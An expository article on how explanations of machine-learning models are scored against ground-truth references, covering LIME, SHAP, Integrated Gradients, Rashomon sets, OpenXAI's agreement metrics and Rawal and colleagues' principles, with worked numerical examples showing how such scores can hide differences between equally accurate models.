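# Judging explanations of AI models by comparison with a ground truth, and what this hides about equally accurate models

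## What is being explained, and how can equally accurate models differ?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that studies why a model gave a particular output. The need for explanations grew as models became larger. A neural network can turn a patient's measurements into a diagnosis through thousands of multiplications, and nobody can tell the reason for the diagnosis by reading them. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for producing explanations. The explanations often contradict one another, so the field also needs a way to score them. A common way is to choose a reference explanation beforehand, usually called the ground truth, and score every other explanation by how closely it matches. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that these scores can stay the same when the model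 changes. Two equally accurate models may reach their predictions differently, and the paper argues that an explanation should show this difference.

### Models, explainers and feature importance

Here, a model is a function *m* that takes a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …) and returns a prediction *m*(*x*). Each number is a feature, such as a blood glucose reading, an age or a loan amount. Rawal and colleagues consider only tables of such numbers and predictions that are either 0 or 1, for instance "not diabetic" and "diabetic". Developers fit the model to examples with known answers, then measure its accuracy as the share of new examples it predicts correctly.

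An explainer is a second procedure, run on the model afterwards. It takes the model and one input and returns a feature-importance explanation *e*, a list of signed numbers showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for that input. A positive number means that the feature pushed the prediction towards the outcome, and a negative number means that it pushed the other way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can check that list against what she knows of the disease.

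LIME, the explainer introduced in the same paper, makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature of an input a number using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes with each one, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's number is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

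Gradient explainers measure the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. The slope can mislead where the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though the input is responsible for the output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a neutral baseline to the input, and in this example it attributes the full output of 1 to the feature.

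These methods can disagree badly on a single case. Rawal and colleagues applied four explainers to one prediction of a neural network that had classed a patient in the Pima Indians dataset as diabetic. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a shorter follow-up, set out what each one returned:

| Explainer | What stands out in its explanation |
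|---|---|
| Gradients | The diabetes pedigree function (a score for family history) comes first, towards diabetes |
| SHAP | Glucose comes first, towards diabetes; body mass index counts against it |
| LIME | Glucose and body mass index count towards diabetes, insulin against it |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose and body mass index count towards diabetes, blood pressure against it |

The patient, the network and the prediction are the same in every row. A doctor who saw the SHAP explanation would conclude that the patient's body mass index was evidence against diabetes, and a doctor who saw the LIME explanation would conclude the opposite.

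More than one of the four can be right, because a slope at a point and a movement away from the average prediction are different quantities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the disagreement in the diabetes case is not unusual. The doctor still has to use one of the four, and developers of explainers have often given her little help in choosing. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of roughly 300 papers proposing new methods, of which one in three supported the method with anecdotes alone and one in seven ran a user study.

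### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Before scoring an explanation, one has to decide which quality to measure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes shows how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation, because it gives her a false reason to trust the prediction.

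An explanation can be very useful when it describes the model accurately but the subject badly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. The LIME explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier was relying on a quirk of the message headers. The explanation is absurd as an account of how to tell the two subjects apart, but it was informative about what this classifier did. A scorer who marked it down for missing the religious vocabulary would have ignored a warning about the classifier.

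Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation looks right to them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

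### The Rashomon set

The newsgroup classifier also shows that an accuracy figure reveals little about how a model works. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) listed "the multiplicity of good models" among the main lessons of machine learning and named it Rashomon, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his argument that if many different models fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from the data which of them resembles the process that generated it.

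The Rashomon set turns this into a definition. Let *F* be a class of models, *L*(*f*) the loss of model *f* (its average error on the task), *f*\* the best model in the class, and ε a small tolerance. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write the set as

R(*F*, *f*\*, ε) = { *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }.

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best. Computing the whole set is generally intractable, so researchers usually train many models and keep those within ε. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and set ε to 15% of the lowest error. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.200, and 16 models had errors of 0.230 or less and so qualified.

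Definitions of the set of equally accurate models vary with the purpose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), measure the tolerance from a chosen reference model, which might be a decision rule already in use at a hospital. Rawal and colleagues describe the set as models that make similar predictions, which is a stronger condition than similar loss. For example, two classifiers that each err on 10% of cases contradict each other on 20% if their errors don't overlap.

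### Two features, two models

Models in the same Rashomon set can rely on different features. In an invented example, 1,000 cases have two features that almost always have the same sign. Model A predicts 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second, while Model B applies the same rule to the second feature and ignores the first.

| First feature | Second feature | Cases | Cases whose true answer is 1 | A predicts | B predicts |
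|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 490 | 490 | 1 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| positive | negative | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Both models are right on all 980 cases where the signs match and on half of the remaining 20, so each gets 990 out of 1,000 right. No rule based on the two signs does better, so both models belong to the Rashomon set no matter how small the tolerance is. Their mechanisms, meaning which features they use and how they compute their output from them, have nothing in common.

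Whether SHAP picks up this difference depends on how it treats a feature that it has not yet revealed. When both features are positive, A predicts 1, against an average prediction of 0.5. Suppose first that SHAP fills in the hidden feature from the whole dataset, regardless of the revealed feature's value. For A, revealing the first feature raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1 in either order, and revealing the second never changes it. The explanation of A is therefore (0.5, 0), and that of B is (0, 0.5).

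Now suppose that SHAP fills in the hidden feature only from cases that match the revealed one. Of the 500 cases with a positive second feature, 490 also have a positive first feature. Revealing the second feature before the first therefore raises A's expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.98, leaving 0.02 for the first. Averaged over the two orders, A's explanation is (0.26, 0.24) and B's is (0.24, 0.26), which are nearly the same.

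Both calculations can reasonably be called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way and offer the first as an approximation for independent features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. The calculations rely on different kinds of input. The first fills in feature values from the whole dataset, which produces many cases with one positive and one negative feature, a combination found in only 2% of the real data.

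Researchers call the range of inputs that occur in real data the data manifold. An on-manifold input lies within that range, and an off-manifold input is an artificial combination outside it. LIME's altered copies are often off-manifold, so the model's outputs for them may mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this worry about tests that alter an image's pixels. The score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training.

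### Three ways for models to differ

First, A and B make conflicting predictions on 20 of the 1,000 real cases. Anyone with access to both models can find those cases without an explainer.

Without the 20 mixed cases, A and B differ only in mechanism. They give the same answer on every case in the data, but A still reads one column and B the other. Rawal and colleagues hold that a score should favour different explanations for two such models, a principle they call model relativism. A lot of earlier work assumed the opposite. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, an explainer that gave A and B different explanations would count as unfaithful for that reason alone. The example counts against the assumption, at least if we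 compare the models' predictions only on real data.

Models can also share a mechanism on all real data and differ only on inputs that do not occur. For example, if neither feature ever exceeds 10, a clause that makes A use the second feature when the first is above 100 never takes effect on a real case. Rawal and colleagues argue that adding such a clause should not change the explanation of a real case. Their practical reason is that someone who wants to hide a model's use of race or sex can add such behaviour just to mislead an explainer that probes artificial inputs.

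A difference in mechanism and a difference in off-manifold behaviour are hard to tell apart from outputs alone. Once the mixed cases are gone, inputs with mixed signs are off-manifold, but they are the only inputs whose outputs can show that A and B read different columns. An observer who won't test them has to inspect the models' internals.

Even an observer who can try any input, real or artificial, cannot distinguish two networks whose outputs are always equal. Sundararajan and colleagues call such networks functionally equivalent and require an explainer to treat them identically, because their internal differences may be accidents of how training began. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP meets this requirement. It can therefore show which features a model's output depends on, but nothing more about the model's internal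 wiring.

When someone has to choose a model, the difference in mechanism matters most. Suppose the second feature is a protected attribute such as sex. A bank that adopts B would then decide loans by sex, while one that adopts A would not, even though the models are equally accurate. Explanations could settle the choice if they were faithful, and the bank would rely on a score to find out whether they are. The question is whether that score would differ between A and B when the explanation is the same.

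## What are explanations compared with, and how is agreement scored?

Scoring explanations by comparison first requires choosing a reference explanation, *e*\*, and an agreement metric, a formula that scores how similar an explainer's output *e* is to *e*\*. For the bank choosing between Model A and Model B, the reference matters more, because if *e*\* is the same for both models, a given explanation gets the same score for both under any agreement metric.

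### Where reference explanations come from

For images and text, people usually supply the reference. They draw a box around the bird in a photograph or trace its outline to make a mask, and an explanation of the prediction "bird" scores well if it highlights pixels inside the box or mask. Medical images need specialist annotators. For example, *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) used 902 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined ten kinds of lung pathology. For text, annotators mark the words that justify a label. They may also write out a reason, and the scorer then counts the words and phrases this reason shares with the generated explanation.

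A reference of this kind records what a person thinks is relevant. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers test explanations, therefore treats agreement with it as evidence of plausibility, with separate tests for faithfulness. In the survey's example, which resembles the newsgroup classifier, a model tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so an accurate explanation of the model scores badly against an outline of the animal.

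Researchers can also generate the data themselves and so decide which features matter. One experiment in the survey used artificial pictures of flowers in which only the colour separated the classes, so the coloured area was the reference. For tabular data, *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes a dataset with ten random features in which the answer depends only on the product of the first two. An explanation of any case should then rank those two highest.

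Planted features are the ones the researcher used to produce the answers, but a model trained on the data may use different ones. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, gives an example with four features. The answers depend on features A and B, but features C and D are correlated with A and B. A model that uses C and D can still be very accurate, and a correct explanation of it would be scored as wrong. Nauta and colleagues advise researchers to check first that the model's accuracy is almost perfect. This check helps but is not sufficient, because Models A and B were each right on 99% of cases while using different features.

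The third source is a model simple enough to read. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers train one, run the explainer on it as if its workings were hidden, and compare the explanation with the coefficients. Because this reference comes from the model itself, a poor score can't be due to a model that failed to learn the planted rule. But explainers are meant for models that nobody can read, and Akhavan Rahnama points out that success on a logistic regression may not carry over to them.

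Some researchers have none of these and use an established explainer's output as the reference. The score then measures how closely a new method reproduces that output.

### What each reference depends on

Rawal and colleagues separate references that are fixed for each input from references that are fixed for each model. A third group changes with both the input and the model.

| Reference | Changes with the input? | Changes with the model? |
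|---|---|---|
| Box, mask or words marked by a person | Yes | No |
| Features planted in synthetic data | Yes, if the rule varies between cases | No |
| Coefficients of a readable model | No | Yes |
| Coefficients multiplied by the input's feature values | Yes | Yes |
| Output of an established explainer | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are the input-only references. A single planted rule for the whole dataset, such as the product of two features, belongs with them because it doesn't depend on the model, although it doesn't vary with the input either. Models A and B would share such a reference. Coefficients, which depend only on the model, would distinguish them, because A has the coefficients (1, 0) and B has (0, 1) when both are written as linear rules.

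The references in the third and fourth rows can rank features in opposite orders for the same prediction. Suppose a logistic regression computes its sum as 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. The coefficients are (2, 1), so they rank the first feature higher for every input. Multiplying them by the values of the input (1, 5) gives (2, 5), so the second feature adds more to the sum and ranks higher. For the input (5, 1), the products are (10, 1) and the first feature ranks higher. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the products are the better reference for explanations of single predictions, because the coefficients describe the model as a whole.

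### The six agreement metrics

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, designed the six metrics that OpenXAI later adopted to measure how far two explainers disagree about the same prediction, without treating either as correct. They first asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement. Of these, 21 relied mainly on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen considered the direction of a feature's contribution, 18 considered the order of the top features, and 16 considered the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary outranked credit score in a loan decision. Each metric formalises one or more of these answers. OpenXAI replaces one of the two explanations with the reference.

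Let *T*ₖ(*e*) be the *k* features with the largest numbers in *e*, ignoring signs. Feature agreement is the share of them that also appear in the reference's top *k*:

FA = |*T*ₖ(*e*) ∩ *T*ₖ(*e*\*)| / *k*.

The next three metrics also divide by *k* but count a shared feature only if it meets a further condition. The last two compare whole rankings. Krishna and colleagues let the user choose which features to rank, while *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks every feature. The rankings below also cover every feature.

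Take the reference *e*\* = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), the explanation *e* = (0.5, 0.1, −0.2) and *k* = 2.

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features common to both | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same rank in both | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign in both | 1/2 |
| Signed-rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same rank and sign | 1/2 |
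| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both | 2/3 |

The two largest numbers in the reference belong to features 1 and 2, and the two largest in the explanation belong to features 1 and 3. Only feature 1 is in both sets, so feature agreement is 1/2. Feature 1 ranks first and is positive in both, so it also meets the conditions of the next three metrics, which are 1/2 as well.

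The reference ranks the features 1, 2, 3 and the explanation ranks them 1, 3, 2, so the differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of features and *d* is a feature's difference in rank. Here it gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Rank correlation is the only one of the six measures that can be negative, and it reaches −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Both rank feature 1 above features 2 and 3, but they order features 2 and 3 differently, so two of the three pairs agree.

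The scores depend heavily on *k*. With *k* = 3, feature agreement rises to 1 because both sets contain every feature. The other three top-*k* scores fall to 1/3 because features 2 and 3 differ in both rank and sign. With *k* = 2, those reversed signs didn't affect sign agreement because neither feature was in both sets.

None of the six metrics depends on the size of the numbers beyond their order. This was deliberate, because 24 of the 25 data scientists thought that values from different explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, are not comparable. As a result, very different explanations can get full marks. Against the same reference, (0.9, −0.8, 0.1) scores 1 on every metric, while (0.6, −0.1, 0.2) has a rank correlation of only 0.5, even though its Euclidean distance from the reference is much smaller (0.22 against 0.58).

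Akhavan Rahnama warns that the choice of similarity measure can change which explainer scores best. The pair above shows this, but the paper's own numerical example doesn't, because the same explanation scores best on all three of its measures. Akhavan Rahnama prefers rank-based measures for tabular data, arguing that users usually see the features sorted by importance.

### Scores for images

An image has too many pixels for a comparison of signs and ranks to mean much, and the reference is usually a region. The simplest score is the hit rate, from a test called the pointing game that *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. The scorer finds the single most important pixel in the explanation. If it lies on an object of the right category it is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss:

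hit rate = hits / (hits + misses).

The paper allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object and averaged the hit rate over categories. On 4,952 test photographs from the PASCAL VOC07 collection, a gradient explainer applied to the network GoogLeNet had a hit rate of 79.3%, compared with 69.5% for always pointing at the centre of the picture, which requires no model. The gap was wider on a harder subset, in which the objects filled less than a quarter of the picture and another category was also present. There the gradient explainer scored 61.4% and pointing at the centre scored 42.6%.

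Overlap with a mask takes the whole region into account. The scorer keeps the pixels whose importance exceeds a threshold, then divides the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union. If the mask covers 20 pixels and the explanation highlights 10, of which 8 are inside the mask, the ratio is 8 / (20 + 10 − 8), or about 0.36.

Baniecki and colleagues use two scores that need no threshold. Mass accuracy is the share of importance inside the mask, the sum of the pixel values within *M* divided by the sum over the whole image:

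mass accuracy = Σ_{*i* ∈ *M*} *e*ᵢ / Σ*ᵢ* *e*ᵢ.

It is a true share only if no pixel has a negative value. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the top *k* pixels that fall inside the mask, where *k* is the number of pixels in the mask. This is the same as feature agreement at that *k*.

An annotator supplies the region in all these scores. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) therefore pairs the pointing game with a second test, which checks whether the highlighted regions are relevant to the classifier, even if they don't match human intuition. Using both tests can reveal a classifier that works well for reasons a person would not expect.

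### OpenXAI

OpenXAI collects these components for tabular data in one piece of software. It has one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, which cover credit, income, health and criminal justice and range from 768 to 102,209 cases. Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Users can run six explainers on these models, along with a baseline that assigns importance at random.

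Six of the eleven metrics are the agreement metrics. Two are sensitivity metrics, which measure how much the output changes when someone alters the features, and three measure how stable an explanation is under small changes. Public leaderboards show the results.

The benchmark obtains references in two ways. For the synthetic data, Agarwal and colleagues generate well-separated clusters of cases with independent features. Each cluster *k* has a list of weights and a mask *m*ₖ of zeros and ones, which selects the features that influence the answer in that cluster. The mask is an input-only reference for every case in the cluster. Because the features are independent, a model can't substitute a correlated feature for one that the mask selects, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that any accurate model must follow the mask. Akhavan Rahnama disputes this, because a plot of a network trained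 on such data showed that its decision boundary near one cluster depended on a feature that the mask excludes.

For the logistic regressions the reference is the list of coefficients, which depends on the model only. The neural networks on real data have no reference, so the agreement metrics don't apply to them. Agarwal and colleagues reported these averages over 1,000 test cases for a logistic regression trained on applications for home-equity credit:

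| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.002 |

SHAP barely beats random numbers on feature agreement and does worse than them on rank agreement. This is because the number SHAP gives a feature of a linear model depends on how far the feature's value is from its average, and the coefficients don't reflect that distance. In a logistic regression with output probability *p*, the slope with respect to feature *j* is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive and the same for every feature, so the slopes always have the same signs and order as the coefficients, and a gradient explainer always gets a perfect score.

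Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value. If OpenXAI had used coefficients multiplied by feature values as its reference, Gradient × Input would have scored 1.000 and plain gradients would have lost their perfect score. So the low scores in the table are weak evidence that SHAP or Gradient × Input misrepresents the model.

### Why researchers compare, and how they used to evaluate

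Comparison is popular largely because it saves time and money. Radiologists have to outline an X-ray only once, and researchers can then test every later explainer against the same outline using only some computing time. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic metrics, lists objectivity and savings in time and money as their advantages over experiments with people. Changing a few settings of an explainer can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of volunteers could judge. Nauta and colleagues also report complaints that user studies are hard to replicate and favour simple explanations that match what participants already expect.

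A comparison is also repeatable, since two laboratories using the same data, model and reference should get the same score. The scores rank explainers, so a developer can try to move up the ranking. Rawal and colleagues reject these particular metrics but want a benchmark for the same reason. They credit much of the past progress in AI to shared tests such as ImageNet for image recognition.

Earlier evaluation practices help explain the appeal. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new way to explain a model (the roughly 300 mentioned earlier). A third of these relied on anecdotes, typically a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers might have picked for that reason. Some form of quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%. User studies appeared in 22%, more than the one in seven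 that Rawal and colleagues cite, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field.

Practice improved somewhat over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotes fell and the share with measurements rose slightly. But 73 papers measured just one property of their explanations, often agreement with prior knowledge. Across the whole set, researchers measured this agreement more often than whether the explanation was correct about the model. By 2025 Dembinsky and colleagues had sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and they still found no consensus on which metrics to use.

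## How can agreement with a reference hide differences between models?

An agreement score combines a reference explanation with a formula for comparing other explanations to it, and either one can hide a difference between models. If the reference stays the same when the model changes, a given explanation gets the same score for every model. If the formula uses only part of the reference, a given explanation also gets the same score for models that differ only in the rest. Rawal and colleagues present both problems as evidence against ground truth, but the problems are separate, and a better formula would solve only the second.

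### Three principles for a score

Rawal and colleagues say that two explanations may differ because the inputs differ, the models differ, or the explainers probed the same model on different artificial inputs. A useful score should respond to a change of input or model and ignore behaviour that appears only on artificial inputs. The paper has one principle for each kind of change.

| Principle | What changes | What the principle requires |
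|---|---|---|
| Local contextualization | The input | The same explanation should not always score best |
| Model relativism | The model | The same explanation should not always score best |
| On-manifold evaluation | Only the model's output on artificial inputs | The score of an explanation should stay the same |

The wording of model relativism became stronger between the two papers. In 2025, a score only had to "not always prefer" the same explanation when the model changes, so one pair of models with different best explanations is enough to meet this requirement. In the 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues want the score to "promote corresponding changes in the explanation" when models in one Rashomon set make similar predictions through different mechanisms. They also want models with the same mechanism to get the same explanation.

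Neither paper states this in symbols, but we can write *E*(*x*, *m*) for the set of explanations that score highest for model *m* on input *x*. The 2025 wording requires *E*(*x*, *m*) and *E*(*x*, *m*′) to differ for at least one pair of models, while the 2026 wording requires this for every pair in the Rashomon set whose mechanisms differ.

Both papers judge existing scores by these principles and find that all six agreement metrics violate local contextualization and model relativism but satisfy on-manifold evaluation, because none of them runs the model on artificial inputs. Sensitivity metrics satisfy the first two principles but violate the third. AXE, the score that Rawal and colleagues propose, satisfies all three.

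Taken literally, the 2026 wording of model relativism can conflict with on-manifold evaluation. Model A uses only the first feature and Model B only the second, so their mechanisms differ and their best explanations should differ too. But without the 20 mixed cases, their outputs differ only on artificial inputs. On-manifold evaluation then requires every explanation to score the same for both models, so they must have the same best explanation. No score can meet both requirements for this pair. In the conclusion of the 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues apply on-manifold evaluation to models that share a mechanism. That removes the conflict, but applying the principle then requires knowing whether two models share a mechanism.

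### A reference that ignores the model

The argument is strongest for references that depend on the input only, such as a box around a bird, words marked by an annotator or features planted in synthetic data. Rawal and colleagues observe that such a reference gives explainers an incentive to return the same explanation for every model in a Rashomon set. They don't derive this, but the derivation is short:

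1. The score is *q*(*x*, *m*, *e*) = *s*(*e*, *e*\*(*x*)), where *s* is the agreement metric. Suppose that *s* reaches its maximum only when *e* = *e*\*(*x*).
2. The model *m* does not appear on the right-hand side, so *e*\*(*x*) is the best-scoring explanation for every model.
3. An explainer that returns *e*\*(*x*) without ever running the model therefore gets the maximum score on every model.
4. A faithful explainer returns the correct explanation of the model, *e*ₘ(*x*), and scores below the maximum whenever *e*ₘ(*x*) differs from *e*\*(*x*).

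If two models have different correct explanations for the same input, the reference can match at most one of them. A faithful explainer will therefore lose marks on at least one of the models.

The six agreement metrics do not quite fit the first step, because they give full marks to a set of explanations rather than to just one. But that set is the same for every model, so a faithful explainer still loses marks when the model's correct explanation lies outside it.

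Suppose a bank asks a lending expert which feature should decide a loan application. The expert names the first feature, income, so the reference is (0.5, 0). Model A decides by income, and Model B by the second feature, sex. The table shows two explainers' feature agreement scores, with *k* = 1, for an application where both features are positive.

| Explainer | Explanation of A | Score | Explanation of B | Score | Average |
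|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always returns the reference | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If the bank chose its explainer by average score, it would choose the one that hides Model B's use of sex. The faithful explainer loses points on Model B, where the bank most needs an accurate explanation.

Rawal and colleagues consider the problem especially common with images, where evaluators often reward an explanation for selecting the right region whether or not the model used it. Suppose three equally accurate networks recognise a bird, one by its beak, another by its wing and the third by the sky behind it. In the pointing game, a faithful explanation of the third network counts as a miss because it points to the sky. For the second network, a faithful explanation that points to the wing and a false one that points to the beak both count as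 hits, because both parts lie on the bird.

This objection is older than the 2025 paper. Agarwal and colleagues raised it against earlier synthetic datasets, using their example of correlated features. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a study of networks whose inputs are graphs of linked nodes, calls the comparison incorrect when the model does not rely on the reference explanation. It adds that even when only one explanation produces the correct label, a trained network may predict poorly and use an entirely different rationale. The study also found that a trivial baseline, such as picking a random node or edge, could recover the reference in some existing benchmarks, so a high score on them did not show that the explainer had found anything in the data.

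Akhavan Rahnama calls the resulting uncertainty a "blame problem". A low score may mean that the explainer misrepresented the model, or that the explainer was right and the model had learned something other than the reference. The score alone can't distinguish the two. The derivation shows that a high score is also ambiguous, since an explainer that never ran the model can get one.

How misleading an input-only reference is depends on how often accurate models depart from it. If the features are independent and only two of them carry information about the answer, an accurate model has to use those two. A faithful explainer then loses nothing on feature agreement, so comparison with the planted features is a reasonable test. Experiments are needed to measure how often accurate models depart from the reference.

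### A reference taken from the model

When the reference consists of a linear model's coefficients, it changes with the model and the derivation above no longer applies. Rawal and colleagues still argue that the agreement metrics violate model relativism. Their example is a linear model with two features,

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂,

with coefficients (*β*₁, *β*₂) = (0.7, 0.3). They compare it with models whose coefficients are (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01), and call these "vastly different models". In all four, both coefficients are positive and the first is larger. The agreement metrics use nothing else about the reference, so any explanation gets the same score for all four models. For example, the explanation (0.5, 0.1) gets full marks each time. The explanation (0.1, 0.5) scores 0 on rank agreement, 1 on sign agreement and −1 on rank correlation each time. (Rawal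 and colleagues describe rank correlation as undefined for two features, but Spearman's formula gives 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order.)

The four models get the same scores because agreement metrics discard magnitudes, which makes them constant over whole regions. Rawal and colleagues explain the identical scores by symmetry. Swapping the explanation and the reference does not change the score, so if the explanation can move within some region without changing the score, the reference can too. This is correct, but Euclidean distance is also symmetric and does not have the problem.

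A calculation that is in neither paper confirms this. It scales each model's coefficients to sum to one and then measures their Euclidean distance from the explanation (0.7, 0.3).

| Coefficients | Scaled coefficients | Score of (0.7, 0.3) on the agreement metrics | Distance from (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.70, 0.30) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | 0.41 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 0.28 |
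| (0.02, 0.01) | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 | 0.05 |

Only the formula has changed; the references are the same ones that Rawal and colleagues use. The distances now separate all four models. They also suggest that the last model is not vastly different from the first. Its coefficients are much smaller, but their ratio is 2 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 in the first model. The difference in overall size matters if the model predicts a price, but not if it has no intercept and predicts 1 whenever the weighted sum is positive, because multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number then leaves every prediction the same.

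The example also includes both models that could plausibly share a Rashomon set and models that probably could not. Suppose all four are classifiers of this kind and the features are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal spread. Any two models then disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between their coefficient lists divided by 180 degrees. The model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) disagrees with (0.99, 0.01) on about 13% of cases, with (0.99, 0.98) on 12% and with (0.02, 0.01) on 2%. In the 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues use (0.5, 0.3) as the second model, which disagrees with the first on about 4% of cases. Its scaled distance from the first is 0.11, and the agreement metrics still don't distinguish the two. Positive correlation between the features would lower all these percentages, so more of the models would fall into one Rashomon set.

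The metrics here break model relativism under the 2026 wording but not under the 2025 wording. The 2025 wording isn't broken because the same explanation does not always score best. For a model with coefficients (0.3, 0.7), the best explanations are those that put the second feature first. The 2026 wording is broken because models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) have exactly the same set of best explanations, even though they weight the features differently.

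Rawal and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the metrics promote the same explanation for both models. An explainer that returned each model's exact coefficients would get full marks on both, and so would one that returned (0.7, 0.3) for both. The metrics therefore don't favour the accurate explainer, but they don't penalise it either. An input-only reference does penalise it, as it did with the bank's faithful explainer.

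Giving accurate and inaccurate explanations the same score can still do harm. Suppose again that the second feature is sex. In the model with coefficients (0.99, 0.98), sex has about half the total weight. An explainer could report the coefficients as (0.99, 0.01), which puts that share at 1%, and get a perfect score on every agreement metric. An auditor who relied on those scores would approve a model in which sex counts almost as much as income.

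Two features are the worst case, however. Leaving aside ties and zeros, *n* features have *n*! possible orders and 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so the metrics can sort explanations into at most *n*! × 2ⁿ groups. That is 8 groups for two features and about 10.3 million for the eight features of the Pima diabetes data. With more features, two models are less likely to match in every rank and sign. The metrics still do not distinguish a feature that dominates from one that barely ranks first, and scores that use only the top few features lose much of the benefit of having more features.

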